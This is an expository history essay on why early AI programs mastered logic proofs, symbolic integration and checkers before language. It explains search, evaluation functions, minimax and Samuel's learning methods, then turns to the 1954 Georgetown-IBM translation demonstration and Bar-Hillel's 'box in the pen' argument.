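# Why early AI mastered calculation and games before language, and what uneven abilities say about intelligence and risk

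## What is being compared: calculation, games and reading

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds programs for tasks people do by thinking. The field took shape in the mid-1950s and has always advanced unevenly. For about sixty years, computers calculated, proved theorems, solved algebra problems and won board games, but no program could read an ordinary paragraph and reliably answer questions about it that a schoolchild could. Large language models, which engineers train to predict the next piece of text, reversed much of that order after 2018. They wrote fluently before they could add reliably. Researchers and philosophers have used this unevenness as evidence about what intelligence is and which machines might be dangerous. How much this evidence can support depends on what they compare.

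ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, had a multiplier for two numbers of up to ten digits each, according to the War Department's 1946 press release *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described*. It could do 360 such multiplications a second, according to the American Physical Society. By 1971 computers did millions of calculations a second but could still fail to understand a two-line story.

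Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, describes city councilmen who refuse some women a permit for a demonstration, either because "they feared violence" or because "they advocated revolution". The grammar is the same in both versions, but readers take "they" to mean the councilmen in the first and the women in the second, because they know that councilmen usually favour public order. A translator into French has to decide which is meant, since French has a masculine "they" and a feminine one, and the wrong choice changes the meaning. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, report a 2016 contest on pronouns that require this sort of knowledge. It drew four entrants, and the best score on its sixty problems was 58 percent. The contest took place seventy years after ENIAC's multiplier, and language models have since scored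 much higher.

### Four kinds of numerical reasoning

The phrase "numerical reasoning" covers four different abilities: arithmetic in hardware, symbolic mathematics, game playing by search, and reasoning about quantities described in words. Computers acquired these abilities in different ways and at different times.

ENIAC's designers built arithmetic into its circuits. Before the machine could run, a scientist had to write equations for the problem and break them into a sequence of elementary steps, such as addition and multiplication. Somebody then set the switches and connected the units. The War Department told the press that ENIAC "does not replace creative thinking". Time magazine wrote that it "does nothing mysterious", because even the most complicated mathematical problem comes down to the four basic operations, repeated thousands of times. This arithmetic was not an achievement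 of AI, because it came about a decade before the field existed and the scientist did the thinking beforehand.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950), a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described a newer use of the same machines. He pointed out that a chess program works on positions, not primarily on numbers. Ordinary computing follows a fixed procedure, but a chess program uses trial and error and something like judgement, and its answers can be better or worse rather than simply right or wrong. Many computer scientists were slow to see the machine this way. In his memoir *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983), one of the field's founders, lists "symbols versus numbers" among the disputes of 1955 to 1965 and says it left AI isolated within computer science.

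In symbolic mathematics, a program transforms expressions instead of calculating numbers. For example, it can replace x² − 1 with (x − 1)(x + 1) by applying a rule that holds for any x. Algebra, integration and proof all work this way. They are hard to program because several rules may apply at each step, and most of them don't lead to a solution.

A game-playing program that uses search tries out moves and the opponent's replies on an internal copy of the board, then picks the move with the best prospects.

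Word problems, which are mathematical problems written in ordinary sentences, differ from pure calculation because the solver must understand the text before doing the arithmetic. Suppose a bus sets off with twelve passengers, five get off at the first stop and two get on. How many people are now on the bus? There are nine passengers, but the answer is ten because the driver, whom the text does not mention, is also on the bus. Understanding the text is the difficult part of such problems, and perfect arithmetic does not help with it.

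Early AI's strengths were mainly in symbolic mathematics and games, which few people expected at the time. Shannon listed machines that might follow from a good chess program, including ones for language translation, symbolic algebra and logical deduction. He thought all of them, translation included, were possible in the immediate future.

### Formal domains and evaluation functions

Chess is a formal domain, which means its rules fully specify the possible moves and what counts as winning. Shannon chose it partly for that reason and partly because many people thought skilful play required thinking. Reading a friend's letter is not a formal domain, because nobody can list the permitted interpretations and no rule determines whether the reader has understood it.

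A problem can have complete rules and still be hard. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰ possible lines of play. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, so a practical program has to stop searching early and estimate.

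The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a rule that scores how promising a position or partial solution is. A few games have an exact one. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, the rule is to write the size of each pile in binary and count the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches become 01, 10 and 11, which puts two 1s in each column, so the player about to move loses.

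Nobody knows a simple exact rule for chess, and Shannon offered an approximate one:

value = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3m + p − 0.5w + 0.1v

Each letter stands for White's total minus Black's: k for kings, q for queens, r for rooks, m for bishops and knights together, p for pawns, w for doubled, backward or isolated pawns, and v for legal moves. The king's weight of 200 makes checkmate outweigh everything else. If White is a knight ahead but Black has two extra pawns and six more legal moves, the position is worth 3 − 2 − 0.6, or 0.4 in White's favour. Shannon described the smaller weights as rough guesses.

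The program applies this formula to positions some moves ahead, assuming that the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the program. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. After Black's best reply to each move, White's score is +1, −7 or −6, so White plays the move that secures +1. The only information the procedure uses about a bishop is how it moves and that it counts for three.

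### Levels of language ability

"Reading" covers as wide a range as "numerical reasoning" does. Winograd's thesis has an example for each of four levels.

- Recognising words. A program meets "running" and finds that it is a form of "run", so the dictionary needs only the root.
- Parsing a sentence, that is, working out its grammatical structure. "He gave the boy plants to water" and "He gave the house plants to charity" have nearly the same sequence of words, but the boy receives plants and the house receives nothing.
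- Choosing among meanings. A red block that supports a pyramid holds it up. A red bloc that supports Egypt takes its side.
- Following a text. Someone asks, "Is there a block on a green table?" and then, "What color is it?" The question is about the block, because the speaker has already given the colour of the table. Had the speaker asked about a green block on a table, "it" would be the table.

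A program cannot complete these levels of ability one after another. Winograd argued that a reader rejects "boy plants" as a unit because the phrase makes no sense, so parsing already depends on meaning.

Common-sense knowledge comes above all four levels. It consists of the everyday facts about objects, people and events that writers assume but do not state. In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd (1973) gives the example of Sam and Bill wanting to take the girls to the movies, but they "didn't have any money". Readers assume that "they" means Sam and Bill. They can't work this out from grammar or a dictionary, but they know that whoever does the inviting usually pays.

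For the comparison with chess, comprehension means getting from a text what a competent reader gets, including what the text leaves unsaid. A program has to show comprehension through its answers or actions, because fluent replies are easy to produce without it. ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, could answer "What time is it?" by asking why the person wanted to know. It did this by rearranging the words. Winograd grouped ELIZA with STUDENT, a program for algebra word problems, as systems whose impressive results depended on severely limiting the kind of understanding they attempted. He wrote that most other programs of the time dealt with a single component of language.

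### What "lagged" can mean

Checkers ratings and reading scores have no common unit, so the statement that reading lagged needs some interpretation.

The claim that AI mastered games before language may mean that programs reached some level in checkers before they reached a comparable level in reading. The length of the lag then depends on which levels count as mastery. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) follows computer checkers from the early 1950s, when Arthur Samuel of IBM began a program that was soon beating him. Chinook, from the University of Alberta, became champion by forfeit in 1994, when Marion Tinsley, the leading human player, fell ill during their match. In 2007 the Alberta group announced a proof that the game ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. The mastery of checkers can therefore be dated to the 1950s, 1994 or 2007, and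 the choice can change the lag by about half a century.

The claim may instead be about how far programs were from human performance at a single date. Around 1960, Samuel's program could beat its author. At about the same time, Bert Green and three colleagues at MIT wrote Baseball, a program that answered typed questions about one season of baseball games. It could find out whom the Red Sox had lost to on a given day but could not handle the question of which team had won the most games, although any child who followed baseball could have understood both questions.

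The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. Question answering looks early if we go by the date of the first working program, since Baseball preceded a machine champion at checkers by more than thirty years, but its performance was far below that of human readers. Distance from human performance is the safer guide for the early decades, because the first program for a task could often do only a small part of it.

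### People as the yardstick

Machines are usually compared with people because this gives different tasks a common unit. The same person can add, play checkers and read, so a machine's ability at each task can be measured by how many people it outperforms. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to do this. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches people across the whole range of mental abilities. The paper lists ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to the machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then record the share of the sample that the machine outperforms on each faculty.

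The outcome is a capability profile, which lists how well a system does at each of several kinds of task rather than giving one overall score. If a machine outperforms 99 percent of people at arithmetic, 60 percent at checkers and 1 percent at reading, its average is about 53, which doesn't describe its ability at any of the three. A profile is jagged when its strengths and weaknesses fall very differently from those of people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the word to describe current systems. How to measure jaggedness is a separate problem.

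*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates capability profiles for several of today's AI systems and finds that they are broadly similar. Language, social cognition and semantic memory (general knowledge) are among the strongest dimensions, though an observer in 1965 would hardly have expected language to rank so high. Planning and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, are among the weakest.

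Measuring programs against people also distorts the comparison. Most adults rarely play checkers or play it well, so a mediocre program outranks many of them. Nearly every adult with a secondary education can read a paragraph, so a reading program could improve for decades and still rank below almost everyone. Part of the apparent gap between games and reading therefore reflects how many people practise each. People also tend to assume that tasks they find easy are simple. This mistake underlies Moravec's paradox, the observation that such tasks are often the hardest to program.

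A more serious problem is that the comparison invites readers to infer one ability from another. People assume that a strong chess player can read a newspaper, and they are almost certainly right, but a chess program's results give no reason to assume the same of the program. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) extends the point to current systems, arguing that because they lack the processes behind human performance, human intuitions about how their behaviour carries over from task to task are "dramatically off the mark".

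Tools also complicate the scoring. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system with its built-in tools, since people will use it that way. They acknowledge that the same reasoning could imply that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### One system or a whole field

The kind of capability profile that Burnell and colleagues propose describes one system, but the unevenness of 1965 was spread across separate programs. Samuel's program played checkers and Baseball answered questions about baseball, and no known program of that year both played checkers and read English. A profile of the period therefore describes the field, showing what the best separate programs could do on each task, though no single program could do them all. Newell gives a similar account, in which researchers took up one task after another, wrote a crude program for each and gradually refined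 it, so that a historian could trace a "geography of tasks". Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, said in a late-1990s interview quoted by American Scientist that the field had "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

The distinction limits what anyone can infer from the early record. If one person plays excellent checkers but cannot read a sentence, a psychologist may learn how a mind can have one ability without the other. Samuel's program could not read because nobody had tried to make it read. Comparing it with Baseball provides evidence about which problems could be solved with the methods, computers and effort of the time, but hardly any about how abilities fit together inside an intelligent system.

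Loading both programs onto one computer would not have changed this. The skills would have had no connection with each other, even though a tester who scored the whole machine could have credited it with both. A person who has never seen checkers can read the rules on the box lid and start to play, which no program of 1965 could do.

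## Proofs, integrals and checkers: the first successes, 1950–1966

Programmers in the 1950s read the rules of a task themselves and rewrote them as instructions for a machine. These instructions let computers prove theorems in logic, solve nearly all of a set of university calculus problems and beat ordinary checkers players. The programs worked by search, trying possible steps, then further steps from each result, until some sequence reached the goal. Programmers put most of their design effort into how the programs chose which steps to try.

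### Logic Theorist

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon specified a theorem-proving program, Logic Theorist, in *The Logic Theory Machine*, a 1956 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. No computer had run the program yet. Their colleague Cliff Shaw later got it working on RAND's own machine.

Logic Theorist dealt with propositional logic, in which letters stand for whole statements and the symbols ¬, ∨ and → mean "not", "or" and "implies". Its problems came from chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, where Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived theorems of logic from five axioms. The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove, using three methods.

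- Substitution. The program looks for an axiom or earlier theorem that turns into the target when other expressions replace its letters.
- Detachment. To prove B, the program finds a known theorem of the form A → B and tries to prove A.
- Chaining. To prove A → C, the program finds a known theorem A → B and tries to prove B → C, or it finds B → C and tries to prove A → B.

Theorem 2.45 of *Principia* illustrates all three. It is ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p, meaning that if "p or q" is false, then p is false. An earlier theorem has the form (A → B) → (¬B → ¬A). Replacing A with p and B with (p ∨ q) turns the right-hand half into the target, so by detachment only p → (p ∨ q) remains to be proved. One axiom gives p → (q ∨ p) by substitution, and another gives (q ∨ p) → (p ∨ q). Chaining them produces p → (p ∨ q), which completes the proof. *Principia* proves p → (p ∨ q) earlier, so a program with the earlier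 theorems in memory can skip the chaining.

This procedure does not depend on what p and q mean, because the program only compares patterns of symbols. The proof would be the same whether p stood for "it is raining" or "the councilmen feared violence".

Newell, Shaw and Simon reported in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) that the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter. Most of the 14 failures came when it ran out of time or memory. It took 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45 and gave up on theorem 2.31 after 23 minutes. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it also found a new and better proof than its inventors had expected for theorem 2.85, which comes after the first 52.

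The program relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often shorten a search but cannot guarantee a solution. Its designers defended this choice by comparing it with a purely automatic procedure that would have needed thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. The logician Hao Wang thought they had picked an unusually bad procedure. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), he reported that his own program, which used a standard method from mathematical logic, had proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, including 2.45 in about three seconds.

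Wang's method puts assumptions to the left of an arrow and possible conclusions to the right. The claim holds if at least one conclusion is true whenever all the assumptions are. For 2.45 the steps are:

1. ¬(p ∨ q) ⇒ ¬p
2. ⇒ ¬p, p ∨ q
3. p ⇒ p ∨ q
4. p ⇒ p, q

A formula that begins with "not" can cross the arrow if it loses the "not", which explains lines 2 and 3. An "or" on the right can split into two conclusions, which gives line 4. The letter p now appears on both sides, so the claim is valid. Each step removes one logical symbol, so the procedure always ends, and it requires no guessing about which theorem might help.

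Wang used a different computer, an IBM 704, and he accepted that people would call the comparison unfair because the two approaches had different aims. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to learn how anyone solves difficult problems, and they modelled their heuristics on human problem solving. Still, Wang's result suggests that the score of 38 out of 52 measures how well one set of heuristics worked and is weak evidence of how hard the theorems were for a machine.

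### SAINT

Integrating an expression means finding a function whose rate of change is that expression. Differentiation, the reverse operation, follows fixed rules, but calculus students must often guess which integration method will work. James Slagle wrote a program to integrate expressions at MIT, with Marvin Minsky as his adviser. He named it SAINT, short for "symbolic automatic integrator", in *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus* (Slagle, 1961).

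SAINT broke an integral into easier ones. It had a table of standard integrals whose answers it could copy, some transformations that were always worth making, and some that might or might not help. Suppose the problem is

∫ (4x³ + x·e^(x²)) dx

The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so SAINT would split this into two subproblems and have to solve both. The first, ∫ 4x³ dx, is 4 times a standard integral and equals x⁴.

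The second, ∫ x·e^(x²) dx, is not in the table, so the program has to choose a method. One option is to write u for x². Since du is then 2x dx, the integral becomes ½ ∫ e^u du, which is a standard form. Another option is integration by parts, a textbook rule for products, which turns the problem into

½x²·e^(x²) − ∫ x³·e^(x²) dx

This step is correct, but the new integral is harder than the old one. SAINT estimated difficulty from how deeply functions were nested and worked on the easier-looking subproblem first. So it would continue with ½ ∫ e^u du, get ½e^u, replace u with x² and give the answer x⁴ + ½e^(x²). (Textbooks add an arbitrary constant.) Anyone can check the answer by differentiating it.

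The problem in this example branches in two ways. A sum splits into subproblems that must all be solved, while a choice of methods creates alternatives, only one of which has to succeed. A program that keeps track of both kinds of branching can abandon a bad method without losing the rest of its work.

Slagle later reported that SAINT solved 52 of 54 problems from MIT, in an average of two minutes each on an IBM 7090. He compared it to a good college freshman. That comparison covers only the integration, because the program received each problem as a formula in a notation prepared for the machine. A freshman also has to read the exam and, for applied questions, work out which integral to compute. SAINT had no information about areas, speeds or anything else that an integral might measure.

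The next such program was Joel Moses's SIN, also from MIT. Moses reported in *Symbolic Integration* (1967) that SIN had several more methods than SAINT and solved most of the same problems in less than a second. Calculus and logic thus both became much easier for machines within a few years, once programmers built in more of the available mathematics.

### Minimax search in checkers

Nobody had a comparable body of theory for checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) estimated that exploring every line of play would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices and take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per nanosecond. He preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. His first version was running on an IBM 701 in 1952.

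The rules of checkers suited the computer well. Samuel stored the position as rows of bits, with one bit for each of the 32 playing squares. To find the pieces that could move diagonally forward to the right, the computer took a row in which every 1 marked an empty square, shifted it four places and kept only the 1s that now coincided with a piece. This took four instructions for all the pieces at once. Finding every available move in a position took 2.6 milliseconds.

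The program built a tree of its legal moves, the opponent's replies and further moves. It then chose a move by minimax, the procedure Shannon had proposed for chess, which rates each move on the assumption that the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program. Samuel pointed out that simply heading for the highest score would be a mistake, because reaching it "would require the cooperation of the opponent".

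Suppose the program has three possible moves and the opponent has three replies to each:

| Program's move | Scores after the three replies | Score the program can count on |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2, +5, +3 | +2 |
| B | +9, −4, +6 | −4 |
| C | +1, +7, 0 | 0 |

The program plays A, which guarantees at least +2, even though the best position in the table comes after B. With a deeper tree, it repeats this calculation at every level, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

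It can reach the same decision with less work. After finding that A is worth +2, it can drop B as soon as it finds the −4, because the third reply cannot raise B's value. It can drop C after the first reply, which already limits C to +1. It then looks at six positions instead of nine. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the move that minimax would choose.

Samuel's program normally looked at least three plies ahead, a ply being one move by one side. It then continued along any branch where a capture was pending, up to 20 plies, because stopping halfway through an exchange would have made the player who captured first seem to be winning. Samuel usually limited the computer to about 30 seconds a move. Later machines used the same basic method. One was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

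### Scoring a position and learning the weights

Like Shannon's formula for chess, Samuel's evaluation function was a weighted sum of features of the board, such as the number of available moves and control of the centre. The program calculated the balance of pieces separately and valued a king at one and a half ordinary men.

Samuel set the sign of the piece balance himself, so that the program always counted having more pieces than its opponent as good. With the sign reversed, he wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away.

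He tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program saved positions from its games with their minimax scores. If a three-ply search reached a saved position whose score had come from another three-ply search, the program was in effect searching six plies ahead. It saved the new score too, so the effective depth could grow from game to game.

In a won ending, such as two kings against one, nearly every move keeps the win available, so a program that scores all wins equally can move its kings about forever. Samuel made his checkers program reduce a score slightly for each ply it carried the score back from the position evaluated. A win in three plies then scored higher than a win in nine, so the program favored moves that finished the game sooner.

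After storing about 53,000 positions, the program played openings well and avoided the obvious traps in endings. Its middle game had hardly improved, because there are so many possible middle-game positions that the same ones seldom recur. Samuel estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many stored positions. He rated this version a "better-than-average novice" but definitely not an expert.

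The other kind of learning changed the weights. Samuel had the computer play both sides, called Alpha and Beta. Beta used the same evaluation function for a whole game, while Alpha adjusted its own after its moves. At each turn Alpha saved the score of the position, and at its next turn it compared that score with the result of a new look-ahead search. If the saved score was +4 and the new search gave +10, the earlier score had probably been too low, so the features that had counted in Alpha's favour deserved more weight and those that had counted against it deserved less. Alpha kept a running record of how often each feature agreed with the direction of the error and set the weights from that record.

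This works because look-ahead makes even a crude evaluation function more reliable. The program learns to match its immediate evaluation of a position to the one it reaches after searching, so it does not need a teacher to mark its moves. Samuel wrote that a perfect version would be equivalent to looking ahead to the end of every game.

The procedure could have produced a useless evaluation function. A function that counted the squares on the board, for example, would always match its own later results because the number of squares never changes, but it wouldn't help choose moves. Samuel prevented this by permanently keeping the piece balance in the score.

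When Alpha won, Beta copied its evaluation function. After Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel needed such a drastic change because small adjustments cannot improve a set of weights that is better than every similar set, even if a very different set would be much better.

Alpha played extremely badly in the first seven games of one test. Some fairly good amateurs who played it around games 15 to 21 agreed that it was "tricky but beatable", and after 28 games people called it a better-than-average player. It was good in the middle game but weak in the opening, and it still could not win with two kings against a lone king in a corner. The rote-learning version had nearly the opposite strengths. Skill was uneven even within checkers, and it depended on how the program had learned.

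Samuel concluded that in eight or ten hours of play, a computer could learn to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program. He and the mathematician Norbert Wiener disagreed in 1960 about what followed from this.

### How strong the program was

Outplaying Samuel was a modest standard, since he described himself as "not a very good checker player". The program's public reputation came largely from one game on 12 July 1962 against Robert Nealey, who resigned after the computer's 27th move. American Scientist describes Nealey as a former champion of Connecticut, while IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* calls him only a "self-described" checkers master.

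The moves suggest that Nealey's mistakes decided the game more than the program's skill did. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Chinook project, judged the position a virtual draw until Nealey moved a piece from square 32 to square 27, according to the blog brainwagon. The blog's author also questions several of Nealey's other moves. Even without such mistakes, a single win would have been weak evidence that the program was strong, because the opponent may have had a bad day.

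Samuel himself supplied much better evidence in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), which reported the program's 1965 match against the world champion, W. F. Hellman. Hellman won all four games played by mail, and the program drew one hurried game across the board. The Pacific Coast champion, K. D. Hanson, also beat recent versions twice. Samuel wrote that the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

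By the mid-1960s, the program could beat most people but not the best players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes Schaeffer's view that the exaggerated story gave the false impression that checkers was solved, and that researchers therefore moved on to chess and largely ignored checkers for more than 25 years.

### What the tasks had in common

The programs for proving theorems, solving integrals and playing checkers all started from a complete statement of the problem, used a short list of legal steps and could test automatically whether they had succeeded, even though the three tasks look very different to a person.

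| | Logic Theorist | SAINT | Samuel's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of the problem | A formula to prove, with axioms and earlier theorems | An expression to integrate | The pieces on the board and whose turn it is |
| Legal steps | Substitution, detachment, chaining | Standard integrals and transformations | Moves and captures |
| Test of success | Every remaining subproblem is a known theorem | No integral remains | The opponent cannot move |

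Because the problem statement was complete, a program never had to supply a missing fact. A checkers position contains everything relevant to the next move, whereas a story about two boys who want to take some girls to the movies leaves out who usually pays. The list of steps was short, so a program could generate every option mechanically. It could then use the test to discard thousands of failed attempts without supervision, so a wrong guess wasted only computer time.

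Samuel had chosen checkers with conditions like these in mind. He wanted a definite goal, an intermediate measure of progress such as the number of pieces, and rules that were definite and known. He added that many economically important problems lacked known rules.

One of Wang's experiments had complete statements and legal steps but no good test of which theorems were worth keeping. He programmed the computer to invent formulas of propositional logic and keep the nontrivial theorems. In an hour, it formed and tested about 14,000 formulas and stored about 1,000. Wang found the result disappointing because the program had discarded too few trivial theorems. It proved theorems easily but selected them badly, since he had an exact rule for whether a formula was a theorem and only a crude one for whether a mathematician would care about it.

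### The growth of search

These successes encouraged bold forecasts about machine intelligence, but the programs were already seriously limited by the number of possibilities, which multiplies with every further step. A checkers player has about six choices at each turn, allowing for compulsory captures, so looking ten plies ahead means examining about 60 million positions.

Samuel found that alpha-beta pruning alone cut the effective number of choices per ply from about six to four. Pruning saves more when the program examines good moves first, because an early strong move lets it reject the others sooner. With Samuel's best method of ordering moves, the effective number fell to 2.6. Better pruning allowed deeper searches, but the number of positions still multiplied with each ply. At 2.6 choices per ply, a ten-ply search required about 14,000 positions and a twenty-ply search about 200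 million. The average game in his first series of learning tests lasted 68 plies, and a search of that length would cover about 10²⁸ positions.

Logic had the same problem in another form. Wang's procedure for propositional logic always ends, but mathematics also needs statements about "all" and "some", and no procedure can settle every case of these. A search for a proof may continue forever, and the program can't tell at any point whether it should stop. An unfinished version of Wang's program still proved about 85 percent of the more than 150 theorems in the relevant chapters of *Principia* in around an hour. He discovered that all the theorems in those chapters belonged to a simpler class for which a terminating method existed, so success on them was a poor guide to harder mathematics.

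Around 1960, Newell, Shaw and Simon tried to replace separate programs for separate tasks with a single one, the General Problem Solver. It compared the current situation with the goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. This worked for small puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A textbook passage collected by Taylor & Francis attributes the program's failure on larger problems to the rapid growth in the number of combinations.

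People play checkers well without examining millions of positions, so Samuel looked to experts for better features for the evaluation function. He consulted some of the best players in the world, but they were "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words". He could not program some of the concepts they seemed to use, and he never found a satisfactory way for the computer to invent features. The program could adjust the weights of the features on his list and swap one listed feature for another, but its progress soon levelled off because the list was inadequate.

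## Machine translation and the meaning of "pen", 1954–1966

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences onto punched cards and fed them into an IBM 701, the model of computer on which Samuel had run his first checkers program. The machine printed English translations, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The demonstration made the front pages of major American newspapers and set off the first large attempt to make computers handle language. Over the next twelve years, while other programs proved theorems and beat ordinary checkers players, American government agencies spent millions of dollars on machine translation. The programs they funded still could not translate scientific articles well enough to use without human editing.

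Translation tests reading because a word in one language often has several equivalents in another, and the translator has to pick one.

### Six rules and 250 dictionary entries

IBM built the system with Georgetown University. Leon Dostert, who had set up the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, led the Georgetown side. The linguist Paul Garvin worked out the rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the historian John Hutchins uses their later papers to reconstruct how the system worked.

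The dictionary had about 250 entries for Russian words, stems and endings. They covered only the words in some sixty sentences the designers had selected, mostly short statements about chemistry. Each entry had at most two English equivalents, along with code numbers that determined which of six rules the program applied and what it checked for in neighboring entries.

Several reporters described how the program chose between "coal" and "angle". When it met the word *ugla*, it split it into the stem *ugl-* and the ending *-a*, then worked through these steps:

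1. The entry for *ugl-* lists "coal" first and "angle" second. Its code, 121, tells the program to look in the next entry for the number 221 or 222.
2. The next entry is the ending *-a*, which carries 222, so the program takes the second translation, "angle". If it had found 221, it would have taken "coal".
3. The ending has a code of its own, 131, which tells the program to look back for the number 23. It finds none, so it translates the ending as "of" and puts this before "angle".

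The output sentence therefore begins "Magnitude of angle". In another sentence the word is *uglya*, and the different ending leads the program to "coal".

Hutchins points out that *ugla* and *uglya* are forms of two different Russian words. The stem was ambiguous only because the program had cut off the ending, so this was not a case of choosing a word's meaning from context. Anyone who knows Russian spelling can tell the two words apart without knowing anything about coal or geometry.

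### Why the method did not grow

The verb *yavlyayetsya* was harder to translate because it can mean "appears", "constitutes" or "is". Garvin included only the first two translations, and the program chose between them using a code attached to the preceding word. The name Vladimir carried the code for "appears", which produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". Nouns such as "law" carried the code for "constitutes". If someone had added a sentence saying that Vladimir is the director, the program would have used "appears" again. Changing the code on "Vladimir" would have made the translation of the sentence about work wrong.

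The program also based translations on the nearest word. In "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the subject is "science", but the program translated the verb according to the code on "compounds". The result was right because "compounds" happened to have a suitable code, which Hutchins calls "a bit of trickery".

Adding more words would have created more conflicts. "Roads" and "troops" carried opposite codes, so that one Russian verb became "are constructed" after "roads" and "line up" after "troops". Any other verb that used the same rule would also have been translated differently after the two nouns, even where English needs the same translation after both.

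The program had no information about which words were nouns, verbs or adjectives. It translated each case ending with a single preposition or left it out, and Garvin had picked the preposition that seemed most frequent. The sample contained no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. With new dictionary entries, the program could have produced more chemistry sentences if they followed patterns such as "They produce X out of Y". Most of the other sentences in the sample depended on codes that Garvin had written specially for them. When Georgetown later started a full-scale project, its researchers examined the coding for a few months and abandoned it.

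Some of this was due to one system's design rather than to translation in general. By 1956 a Soviet group had a small English–Russian system with about 950 English words. Its dictionary recorded grammatical information about each word, and Hutchins judges that the group could easily expand it to new subjects.

### The promises of 1954

Dostert predicted that translation by computer in important areas of several languages might be "an accomplished fact" in five years, or perhaps three. He estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which meant about seventeen times as many rules as in the demonstration for eighty times the vocabulary. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM said the company would design a special translating machine, which should be ready in three to five years.

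Dostert was more careful about what the system could already do. He said that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one, and he called the demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. IBM's press release also included a warning, which few reporters repeated, that even this small piece of two languages had needed two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating a guided missile's flight.

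The demonstration was weak support for the forecasts because its designers had fitted the dictionary to the test sentences instead of using sentences they had not seen. But it was very effective at raising money. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) funded the Georgetown project through the National Science Foundation, at first with about $400,000 over three years and later with nearly $1.5 million.

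Other groups soon started work. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working full-time on machine translation worldwide at the end of 1958, at a cost of about $3 million that year, up from about three people and $10,000 in 1952. Samuel's checkers program and Slagle's SAINT were each largely the work of one person, so lack of effort cannot explain why translation fell behind checkers and calculus.

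### The box in the pen

In 1951 MIT appointed Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, to study the prospects of machine translation, and he organised the field's first conference the following year. By 1960 he thought that his colleagues had solved many problems but "just the simplest ones". He gave his reason in an appendix to his survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960).

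The appendix contains a very short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." John is very happy. Bar-Hillel's argument about this story has seven steps:

1. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. (He ignored its other meanings for simplicity.)
2. Every competent reader of the story takes it to mean the enclosure, so a good translation must use a word for an enclosure.
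3. The grammar allows both meanings, and the neighbouring words do not settle the choice.
4. Readers settle it because they know that a toy box is too big to go inside a writing pen but fits easily inside a playpen.
5. Computers do not have this knowledge, and no existing dictionary or program supplies it.
6. Nobody can supply it, because the machine would need "a universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary.
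7. Therefore no "existing or imaginable program" can work out what "pen" means here, and fully automatic translation of high quality is out of reach.

In the third step, Bar-Hillel argued that surrounding words make a word's meaning clear only to an intelligent reader, who brings knowledge to the text. This contradicted a popular idea from the mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research. Weaver had suggested that a word's meaning becomes clear if one can see enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel offered two sentences as a test, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". A program that picks the French word *plume*, a writing pen, whenever "inkstand" is nearby would get the first sentence right and the second wrong.

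Both sentences contain the same words, so a method that only records which words occur together has to treat them alike. Their grammar is the same too. Grammar and a list of neighbouring words are therefore not enough, even when both are accurate. The example doesn't rule out a program learning some of the missing knowledge from the order of words in a very large amount of text, which is roughly what statistical translation later attempted.

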